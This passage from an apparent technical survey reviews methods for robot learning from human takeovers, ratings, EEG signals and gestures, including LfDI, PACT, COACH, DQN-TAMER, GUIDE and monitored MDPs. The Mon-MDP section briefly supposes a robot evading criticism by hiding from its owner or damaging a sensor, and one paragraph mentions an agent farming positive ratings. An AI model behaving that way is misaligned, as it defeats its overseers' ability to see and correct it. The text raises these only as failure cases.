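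LfDI instead compares stretches of behaviour in pairs. Suppose a supervisor with threshold $\alpha_i$ ended stretch $i$ by taking over, while a supervisor with threshold $\alpha_j$ let stretch $j$ pass. The cost of $i$ then exceeded $\alpha_i$, and the cost of $j$ did not exceed $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i$ is at least as high as $\alpha_j$, stretch $i$ must have had the higher cost. If $\alpha_i$ is lower, the supervisor of $j$ was less attentive and may have let a worse stretch pass, so the pair can't be ranked.

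A neural network learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step from these pairs. With $C_i$ as the sum of the learned costs in stretch $i$, the model's probability that $i$ was the costlier one is:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

For example, sums of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training raises this probability for the pairs where the answer is known. A harmless step that appears in both kinds of stretch can't explain the difference between them, so with enough pairs, training should assign the cost to the steps that occur mainly before takeovers.

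Comparisons alone constrain the costs only weakly. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random errors to the expert's actions and train the network to predict the size of each error. Without this second training task, their simulated car failed in 99% of runs on the highway.

Training then adjusts the robot's policy to minimize the following total, where $a$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s$:

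$$c(s,a)^2 + \lVert a-a^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes actions with a high predicted cost and applies in every recorded state. The second pulls the policy towards the expert's action $a^*$ and applies only where the expert had control. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The first term can discourage the drifting robot from continuing to drift at 10 cm, although nobody demonstrated how to stop.

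The method also requires the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps or had made a similarly serious mistake, a 3 that it needed rescuing immediately, and a 4 that the rescue came too late. The scale mostly measures how bad the situation had become, which is probably easier to judge than the delay in seconds. Supervisors can give the ratings after all the data has been collected, and crashes in unsupervised runs automatically count as a 4.

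### How much the delay mattered

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a car in three traffic simulations, but don't report how many took part. The researchers asked supervisors to take over later as the car improved, so some of the delay was deliberate, but supervisors also reacted too late unintentionally. A run failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle. Some runs neither failed nor finished.

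| Method | Highway: failed | Roundabout: finished | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: finished | Intersection: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| Preference comparisons | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Cost learned only from added errors | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI's advantage was largest on the highway, where people had intervened more than 2,200 times. The LfDI car also got nearly twice as far there as the HG-DAgger car, at a slightly lower speed. At the intersection, it finished no more often than the others, perhaps because crashed vehicles in the simulation often blocked the road.

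Some of the highway result comes from information that HG-DAgger doesn't use. Without the unsupervised runs, the LfDI car failed 50% of the time. It failed 58% of the time when the supervisors' ratings of their own lateness were replaced with the lateness the researchers had asked for. Both rates are well below 83%, but the second shows how much the method relies on supervisors who can judge how late they are.

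The cleanest evidence that late corrections are less effective comes from a simulated expert whose corrections were otherwise ideal. Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid, which is too difficult for people to control, so a program with access to an expert policy decided when to take over. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with low, average and high delays. As the delay increased, its score fell from 4,165 to 3,714 and then 3,343, a loss of about a fifth, and its rate of early terminations tripled.

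On the high-delay humanoid data, with 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863. It beat HG-DAgger, but its lead over the preference-comparison method, which scored 3,739, was well within one standard deviation.

Another way to avoid late takeovers is to have the robot request them. ThriftyDAgger, one of the methods in *Physical AI*, asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. How well it works depends on the accuracy of those two estimates. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) directs requests to the states where the robot's action would differ most from the expert's. It tests this with a simulated expert that is always available, but a person might be slow to answer.

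### Taking back credit for the steps before a takeover

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address the second flaw, undeserved credit for the mistake, with PACT, an extension of HIL-SERL. PACT first locates the stretch of poor behaviour. It uses a progress model trained on 20 human demonstrations, with each frame labelled by the fraction of the demonstration completed so far. When the robot later needs a human takeover and then succeeds, PACT runs this model over the recording. The poor stretch begins where predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends where progress starts to rise steadily again or, if that doesn't happen, at the takeover.

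PACT then compares two values at the moment of the takeover, the critic's value for the robot's own action and its value for the person's. (The critic is the network that estimates returns.) The person has just shown which action they prefer, so if the critic values the robot's action more highly, it is wrong by at least the difference:

$$A = \max\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\ 0\bigr)$$

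For each step in the poor stretch before the takeover, PACT subtracts a share of $A$ from the value that the critic learns. The share is 100% at the last step, about 22% halfway and 5% at the first, because later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. If the critic's value is 0.7 for the robot's action and 0.6 for the person's, $A$ is 0.1, so the last step loses 0.1 and the first loses 0.005. A separate training term moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

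If the critic already rates the person's action higher, $A$ is 0 and PACT makes no correction, even if both ratings are far too high.

Human operators trained a real robot arm on five tasks, and Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL alone:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|
| Press down a toaster's handle | 85% | 95% |
| Fit a block into a slot | 73% | 90% |
| Pick out a banana | 67% | 95% |
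| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% |
| Move a part from one peg to another | 10% | 62.5% |
| Average | 58% | 82.5% |

PACT also took less time, averaging 63 minutes instead of 81, and operators had control for 32% of the steps instead of 47%. The difference in operator control is weaker evidence because it depends on when the operators chose to step in. The credit correction to the critic seems to matter, at least in the block-fitting task, where removing it lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%. Removing the policy's extra training term lowered success to 80%.

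Liu and colleagues also compared the critic's values for the poor stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's values were higher than the returns in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were lower in all five, and in four of them they were further from the returns than HIL-SERL's. However, the returns include the rescue, so the right value for a mistake that needed one is lower than the return that followed it. This comparison can't show how much lower.

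PACT's progress model assumes that a good attempt moves steadily towards completion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be inaccurate on repetitive tasks or tasks where progress must temporarily reverse.

A simpler approach is to withhold the success or failure label from everything a person might have influenced. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, apply the label only to what the robot does after the last human takeover. The person's actions still serve as demonstrations. This labelling rule needs no progress model, but good steps before the mistake also lose their label. On three real tasks in which a two-armed robot put objects into soft pouches or bags, success rose from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88% and 12% to 38% after several rounds of training. The method also rewards speed and weights the training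 data differently, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the labelling rule.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a small penalty for the steps just before a human takes over. The last step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the one before that 0.018, while success earns 10. In an easy peg-fitting task on a real arm, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help.

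Their robot takes seven steps a second, so the penalty reaches back only 0.43 seconds. That short window suits their setup because they told operators to step in when a motion looked likely to cause a failure. If a supervisor reacted more slowly, the penalty would fall on the wrong steps, which is a risk with any fixed delay window.

### When a correction should count

Many of these methods assume that human corrections are good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies Physical Intelligence's method to humanoid robots in shops, labels every human correction as positive, even if the value function gives it a low score. But a person who grabs the controls in a hurry may only be moving the robot somewhere safe.

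Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's, and have the robot learn how much that preference should count in each state. A network they call the gate outputs a weight $\beta(s)$ between 0 and 1. In states where a person took over, they train it towards:

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})\bigr)$$

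Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the action the robot would take now, rather than the one it took at the time. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. If it rates the person's action higher by 0.5, the target is 0.62, and if it rates the robot's higher by 0.5, the target is 0.38. The preference therefore counts for less as the robot's actions become as good as the person's. In states from the robot's own driving, training pushes the weight towards 0.

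The policy learns from the success mark in the usual way. It also moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength set by $\beta(s)$.

Human operators trained a real Franka arm on three tasks. OHP-RL had five competitors, and all success rates are for the trained robot working alone:

| Method | How it uses takeovers | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
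|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | As preferences, weighted by state | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | Copies them while also learning from reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP (modified) | Through the critic's values | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | As extra experience for the critic | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | Copies them, without a reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Through the critic's values, without a reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

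The two methods trained without a success signal came last on every task. OHP-RL succeeded only 34% of the time on the bell task when the researchers removed reinforcement learning from its policy training. Takeovers show the robot what to avoid, but these robots also needed feedback on whether they had finished the task.

The evidence for the gate is less clear. With a weight of 0.5 in every state, success on the bell fell to 76%. But when Mo and colleagues kept the gate and trained it towards 0.5 in every takeover state, ignoring the critic, success still reached 100%, though each press took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning where people tend to take over, and less from judging whether their action was better.

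In the sandbag task, when operators only moved the arm away from danger without putting it back on course, SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. SILRI's rate fell more because SILRI copies the operator's corrections, and these weren't worth copying.

OHP-RL still does not address late corrections, because it stores a preference only for the steps where the person has control. If the operator takes over just before a collision, the robot learns no preference for the earlier steps that led up to that point.

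### Reading disapproval from brain signals

Takeovers and success marks both depend on a person choosing to act. When people notice a mistake, their brains also produce a characteristic, involuntary electrical response called the error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can record (electroencephalography, or EEG). An observer who is paying attention can't withhold it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses this response as a reward. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ that a two-second stretch of EEG contains the response, and the robot receives $1-p$ on top of the task's own rewards.

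Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward for a simulated arm that had to move a can past four obstacles. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added a programmed score for staying close to an ideal path. The third used brain signals from 12 people, decoded by a classifier. In the last third of training, the average success rates were 0% with the sparse reward, 54% with the dense one and 39% with brain signals. Kim and colleagues call the last two comparable. The gap is 15 percentage points, but results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. Both clearly did far better than the sparse reward, even though the classifier was typically right only 70% to 90% of the time.

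However, none of the 12 people trained or saw the simulated robot. Kim and colleagues replayed signals recorded in an earlier experiment, in which these people watched a real robot. For a replayed signal to provide useful feedback, a program has to choose a recording that fits what the simulated arm has just done, so the program must already be able to detect a mistake. The earlier experiment also supplied the exact moment of each event, so the classifier always received the correct two seconds of the recording. With a live observer, the system would have to find that moment itself and then determine which of the arm's recent movements the person had reacted to.

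## What happens when feedback is occasional and then stops

A user with a remote control may leave before training ends, while supervisors who correct a robot by taking over its controls usually stay. Li and colleagues note that in several TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. Dwindling feedback was also a problem for Cobot.

A user may stop giving feedback because they are tired or satisfied with what the robot does. They may also be judging the robot against its own recent behaviour, so a step that looked impressive in the first minute looks ordinary in the tenth. A tired user's earlier ratings are still right, and a satisfied user wants the robot to carry on. But if the user's standards have changed, the old ratings are out of date, and a robot that keeps learning from them may learn the wrong thing.

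Designers have tried to keep trainers giving feedback. Li and colleagues found that trainers gave more feedback and ended up with better agents when the agent showed them how it compared with other people's agents. Their later TAMER study of 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, also supported adding competition. They also describe an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made the agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a gentler option, having the agent ask for feedback in particular states.

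### The same step, rewarded or punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's standards depend on the learner's behaviour. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green tiles. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

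Each worker watched three walks and rated every step on a slider, which the researchers coded from -50 to 50 with "do nothing" at 0. In the first two walks the dog behaved as the researchers had described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the workers judged the same first step:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
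| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. Fatigue can't explain why feedback changed sign after two short walks. The positive ratings for the formerly bad dog varied a lot and were barely statistically significant, but that group clearly differed from the other two.

In this experiment, a trainer's judgment depended on the dog's earlier behavior as well as on the state and the action. TAMER, SABL and policy shaping all assume that it depends only on the state and the action.

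### COACH

The same paper introduces COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over what the agent usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the action's value under the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average value of all actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

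Suppose that going forward in cell 4 of the corridor is worth 1 more than going back. The right feedback then depends on the robot's habits:

| How often the robot goes forward | Advantage of going forward | Advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | +0.5 | -0.5 |
| 90% | +0.1 | -0.9 |
| 99% | +0.01 | -0.99 |

As the robot adopts a good action, praise for that action should fade to almost nothing, and criticism of mistakes should grow. A trainer who stops praising a good action once it is a habit is giving accurate feedback, because the action's advantage is about 0.

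The advantage of a mediocre action can also change sign, depending on what the agent usually does. If three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst, and about -1 for an agent that nearly always picks the best. This matches the ratings of the dogs that had been bad and those that had been good, but not the ratings of the alright dogs. The alright dogs were repeating their usual route, so their advantage was 0, yet they got the lowest ratings of all. The workers seem to have expected improvement, so people's feedback resembles an advantage but isn't exactly one.

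COACH has no reward model. It uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ keeps the updates from favouring actions merely because the agent takes them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, each update is on average a step towards a higher return. The policy therefore converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small adjustment would improve.

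When the user gives no feedback, $f$ is 0 and the policy doesn't change. If the user misses half the steps at random, the average update points in the same direction but is half as large, so the agent learns more slowly.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predict that a settled habit is hard to change. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the preference for going forward, which is 0 when the robot goes forward half the time and 4.6 when it goes forward 99% of the time. The user wants it to stop and presses -1 for each step forward. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first press lowers the preference by only 0.002, because the gradient is tiny when a policy is nearly certain. Getting the robot back to 50% would take about 500 punishments. An algorithm that subtracted 0.2 from the preference each time would need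 23. Najar and colleagues did not test their prediction. On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant of COACH that changes the preferences directly, which avoids most of the problem.

That robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Real-time COACH, the version used on it, assigns feedback to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and keeps two eligibility traces. Ordinary presses of +1 and -1 use a trace that loses half its weight in roughly half a second. A special +4 press uses a trace that takes nearly four minutes to lose half its weight, so the trainer can reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

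COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the trial shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer but little about how it compares with TAMER when other people do the training.

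### How fading praise confuses a reward model

If the user's rating of the same step drops from +1 to +0.1 as the robot improves, a reward model like TAMER's treats the later rating as a correction of the earlier one.

When a user's praise fades, old behaviour can return. Suppose a robot begins by standing still, and the user gives it +0.5 for moving slowly. Then it tries moving fast and gets +1. As fast movement becomes normal, the user's praise for it fades to +0.1. The model's prediction for moving fast falls too, but its prediction for moving slowly stays at 0.5, because the robot hasn't moved slowly since. Once the prediction for moving fast drops below 0.5, the robot slows down.

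MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose with the TurtleBot. Using TAMER, they first trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. They then trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's predicted reward for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

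*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* puts TAMER and COACH in different categories. TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human approval, while COACH uses approval to steer the policy's updates. Unlike COACH, a reward model can still rate new behaviour after the user has left.

### DQN-TAMER and the trainer who leaves

In 2018, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues combined a person's feedback with a task reward that doesn't depend on anyone watching. Their algorithm, *DQN-TAMER*, learns two functions separately. One is $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, the expected return from the task's own rewards, which it learns with a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The other is $\hat{H}(s,a)$, a reward model that it trains as Deep TAMER does. The greedy action is the one with the highest weighted sum:

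$$\arg\max_a\; \alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1. The algorithm multiplies $\alpha_h$ by 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer's weight falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and the trainer's influence eventually disappears. The agent mostly goes where the trainer would approve at first, then comes to rely on what it has learned from the task.

Arakawa and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers, which let them vary one flaw in the feedback at a time. The simulated trainer gave only +1 or -1. Its feedback was on time 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time, while the learners assumed all three were equally likely. The trainer also skipped feedback at random, and in some tests it stopped giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes.

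The agents learned two tasks. In an 8 by 8 maze, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and each step subtracted 0.01. The trainer approved of any move that reduced the distance to the goal (ignoring walls). In the other task, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. The researchers averaged 30 runs, leaving out the extremes, and compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, with DQN alone and with a DQN that added the feedback to the task's reward.

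Adding feedback to the reward worked better than DQN alone when the feedback was prompt, but a delay of one or two steps removed that advantage. All the methods that used feedback did worse when it was rarer. Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback, did particularly badly, while DQN-TAMER did best.

After the trainer left, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task and outperformed the others in both tasks. The DQN that added feedback to its reward had been earning about 0.99 for a step towards the goal and now earned -0.01, so all its learned values were too high and it had to correct them. In DQN-TAMER, $\hat{Q}$ never included the feedback, so the trainer's departure didn't affect it.

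The design's weakness is that $\alpha_h$ falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of how good the trainer's advice was. Where a wall forces a detour, the simulated trainer disapproves of the right move and approves of the wrong one, which can put the wrong move ahead by up to 2 in $\hat{H}$. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, the right move in this maze is typically worth only about 0.04 more than the wrong one in $\hat{Q}$. The agent would then follow the mistaken advice until $\alpha_h$ fell below 0.02, after about 39,000 steps. A user who gave bad advice and left could hold the agent back for a long time.

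A real person gave feedback only in a demonstration, where a small robot car learned its way through a maze from its user's facial expressions, even though the software misread about 15% of them. The demonstration did not compare the method with others, so the rankings above apply only to simulated trainers that drop feedback at random and never change their standards.

### A model in place of the trainer

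DQN-TAMER needs a task reward that is good enough for the agent to finish learning the task after feedback stops. If the reward is too sparse for that, the reward model can replace the trainer. The agent keeps acting, the model scores each step, and a standard algorithm learns from those scores.

The model is trained only on behaviour the trainer saw, so its predictions can be wrong for other behaviour. For example, a delivery robot might drive at up to 1 metre per second during training, with a user who praises it for going faster. The model may well predict even more praise at 3 metres per second, because the user never punished that speed. If the user were still there, the first reckless run would earn a -1 and correct the model, but after the user leaves, the error goes uncorrected.

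Training also favours actions that the model overrates. Suppose the robot can choose among equally good actions, and the model's errors on unfamiliar actions are random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the robot picks the action with the highest predicted rating out of 10, the model will overrate that action by 0.46 on average. With 100 actions, the average rises to 0.75. So as the policy moves further from the behaviour that the user judged, it has more unfamiliar actions to choose from, and the model's ratings become less reliable.

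*CueLearner* (2025), a method that learns how a trainer would adjust an agent's actions, has the same limit because its data covers only what the original policy did. It offers two remedies. The designer can collect new feedback on the adjusted actions and retrain the model, which requires the trainer to come back. If the best action is probably close to the original one, the designer can instead restrict how far the agent may move from it, which gives up any improvement beyond that distance.

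Zhang, Ji and colleagues tried a stand-in model in *GUIDE* (2024) with 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. Participants gave a continuous rating at every step by moving a mouse over a window rather than pressing buttons. GUIDE shifted these ratings back by a fixed two seconds in one task and one second in the other two, then added them to the task's reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the ratings from the agent's observations and actions. After 10 minutes the participant stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for another 10 minutes of training.

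Adding ratings to the reward with a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, as GUIDE does, can encourage the agent to wander around collecting positive ratings instead of finishing the task. These tasks give it no reason to do so. In two of them, finding a treasure in a maze and catching an opponent who hides, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for success. Ratings range from -1 to 1, so even the highest rating at every step would only cancel the step penalty. In the third task, bowling, each game has ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it to collect more ratings.

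In the two maze tasks, DDPG agents with a trainer had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG agents without one. Averaged over all 50 participants, GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally.

It's harder to tell how much the stand-in contributed. The DDPG agents had never had a trainer, so GUIDE's agents were already ahead when the participants stopped giving feedback, and those agents continued to receive the task's reward. The Deep TAMER agents had human trainers for just as long but learned from the feedback differently, so that comparison doesn't isolate the stand-in's effect either. Zhang and colleagues plotted the stand-in's predictions for behaviour it hadn't seen. The predictions looked sensible, but they don't measure its effect on learning.

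### Turning ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants and found many of them inconsistent. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring early on, and later expect it to head for the target. The variation in their plots fits this explanation, but would also fit a distracted participant.

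A network that learns to predict such ratings can rank two behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose a participant rates exploring at 0.8 nine times early in the session. Later, having become stricter, they rate exploring at -0.1 once and heading for the treasure at 0.5. The average rating for exploring is 0.71, so the network would rank it above heading for the treasure, although the participant preferred heading for the treasure the only time they saw both.

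Pref-GUIDE therefore learns only from comparisons between ratings given close together. It takes 10 consecutive ratings, which cover about 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, but if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Pref-GUIDE then moves this 10-rating window forward by one rating and repeats. It trains a reward model on the pairs using the same formula that LfDI applies to stretches of driving.

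There is a good reason for this to work if feedback is an advantage. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) - A^{\pi}(s,b) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

The agent's usual performance, $V^{\pi}(s)$, cancels out. This term rises as the agent improves, which makes old ratings look too high. In Pref-GUIDE it cancels only approximately, because the agent passes through different states within the 5 seconds.

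Ji and Chen started each agent from where GUIDE's participants stopped giving feedback, after 5 minutes in bowling and 10 in the other tasks. They then trained it for another 15 or 50 minutes with different reward models. Because the agents shared the same period of human training, this tests the stand-in much better than GUIDE's own experiment did.

With ratings from the 15 participants who did best on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE's reward models produced better agents than GUIDE's in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50, Pref-GUIDE's agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure task. So the comparisons helped when the ratings were reasonably careful, but couldn't make up for careless ones. Removing either the short window or the ties noticeably reduced performance.

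A second version of Pref-GUIDE has the 50 participants' models vote on every pair. If 40 models score the first behaviour higher and 10 the second, the label for the pair is 0.8, and a final reward model learns from those labels. Voting did better than GUIDE and the first version in every task and with both groups of participants. In the two maze tasks it also beat a reward that experts had written by hand, based on the distance to the target and the area explored. Training one model on everyone's pooled ratings did better than voting for the bowling task, but worse for the mazes.

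The voting result doesn't carry over directly to a single user. In the maze tasks, each agent that learned from the vote drew on 500 minutes of feedback, compared with 10 for an agent that used its own trainer's model. Someone teaching a robot at home couldn't collect 500 minutes of feedback, though a company with many users could. Agents in both versions also had access to the task's reward, so Ji and Chen's results don't show how long an agent could keep improving with a reward model alone.

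### Instructions that outlast the teacher

An agent can also manage with less feedback if it learns from other things people do while teaching. Najar and colleagues let the teacher add gestures, such as pointing left, to tell the robot what to do next. The robot recognizes each gesture but isn't given its meaning in advance.

It remembers which gesture it saw in which state, so the teacher needs to give each instruction only once. It works out the meaning from its own learning. Suppose the teacher has pointed left in twelve different states. Whenever feedback or reward makes the robot more inclined to turn left in one of them, it also becomes more inclined to interpret that gesture as "turn left", by the same amount:

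$$\Delta p(i,a) = \Delta p(s,a)$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the robot's preference for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(i,a)$ is its preference for that action when it remembers gesture $i$. Feedback in one state therefore helps in the other eleven, including those where the teacher never comments on an action. To choose an action, the robot follows whichever set of preferences is more decisive.

Najar and colleagues tested this in simulation with a teacher who judged only some combinations of state and action. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of the successful runs had learned a maze, out of 1,000 runs per setting:

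| What the robot learns from | All combinations judged | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 393 | 11,000 | 16,000 (414 runs failed) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Feedback and task reward | 393 | 605 | 9,904 | 19,000 | 24,000 | 25,000 |
| Feedback and gestures | 39 | 42 | 55 | 148 | 1,349 (1 run failed) | Failed |
| Feedback, gestures and task reward | 39 | 40 | 44 | 429 | 1,278 | 3,011 |

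When the robot learned only from feedback, learning slowed badly if even a small share of combinations received no feedback. Adding a task reward prevented failure, but learning was still slow. Gestures helped most, and with both gestures and the task reward, the robot could learn without any feedback.

Adding the reward didn't always help. When the teacher judged 30% of combinations, the robot needed up to 429 steps with the reward and 148 without it. Many places in this maze have two equally good moves, and if the robot learns one from the reward while the teacher points to the other, it can misinterpret the gesture. Najar and colleagues observed this problem when gestures were rare, and it may be the cause here too.

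Gestures add some work for the teacher, who is assumed in these tests to give an instruction for every state. With complete feedback, learning the maze took at most 181 gestures and 46 judgments, compared with 568 judgments without gestures. On a real robot that sorted objects, gestures cut average training time on the harder version of the task from 67 minutes to 31, but the only teacher was the first author, who gave feedback after every action. The evidence that gestures make up for missing feedback therefore comes only from the simulation.

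## Learning when the reward exists but the agent cannot see it

DQN-TAMER and Pref-GUIDE let an agent keep learning after its trainer has gone, but they give it no way to respond to the absence, such as saving an unfamiliar chore until the trainer is back. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework that includes such choices.

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) has two parts. The *environment* is the task, with its usual state $s^E$, action $a^E$ and reward $r^E$. The *monitor* controls whether the agent sees that reward. It has a state $s^M$, such as whether the user is in the room, and actions $a^M$, such as calling the user. It also has its own reward $r^M$, which is often a cost for being watched. At every step the agent chooses an action for each part. It then sees $r^M$ and a *proxy reward* $\hat r^E$, which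 is either a number or ⊥, for "unobserved". Its goal is to maximize

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\bigl(r^E_t + r^M_t\bigr)$$

The return includes the true reward, not the proxy the agent observes. If a supervisor leaves the room and the corridor robot then steps back, the robot receives ⊥, but the step still lowers its return by 1.

Parisi and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills water while its owner is out. The robot shouldn't take the missing feedback to mean that all behaviour is equally good, or learn to escape criticism by staying out of sight or damaging a sensor. A designer could instead treat the feedback as delayed, with the owner punishing the robot on finding the wet floor. But the punishment would then depend on a much earlier event, which the robot's state would have to record.

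Sparse rewards and unobserved rewards need different remedies. If a sensor gives a reward only at the goal, the robot can find it by exploring further, but if the reward comes from a user who isn't looking, the robot can reach the goal and still not learn its value. An unobserved reward also differs from a hidden environment state. A robot that can't tell cell 4 from cell 6 needs that information every time it acts, whereas an unobserved reward only hinders learning. Once the robot knows the reward for each action, it can behave perfectly without seeing another reward.

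### Why "unobserved" is not zero

Suppose a robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, and can have its owner watch any step at a cost of 0.2:

| Action | Watched | Unwatched, true reward | Unwatched, with ⊥ recorded as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant | +0.8 | +1 | 0 |
| Water a wet plant | -1.2 | -1 | 0 |

The best policy is to water dry plants without calling the owner. If the agent records ⊥ as 0, watering a dry plant seems worthwhile only while the owner is watching, and overwatering seems to carry no penalty when nobody is watching. More training wouldn't correct this, because the zeros change which policy earns the most recorded reward.

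*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tested this in a simulated room of 10 by 10 cells with eight plants that dry out at random. Besides the rewards above, the robot lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A learner that recorded ⊥ as 0 ended up always asking its owner to watch. This is worse than predicted in the table, because asking during an ordinary move loses 0.2 and gains nothing. A learner that skipped every unobserved step never learned the reward for watering unwatched, so it asked whenever it watered.

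The learner that did best trained a reward model on the rewards it saw, then used the model's predictions to update its values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(\hat R(s^E,a^E) + r^M + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

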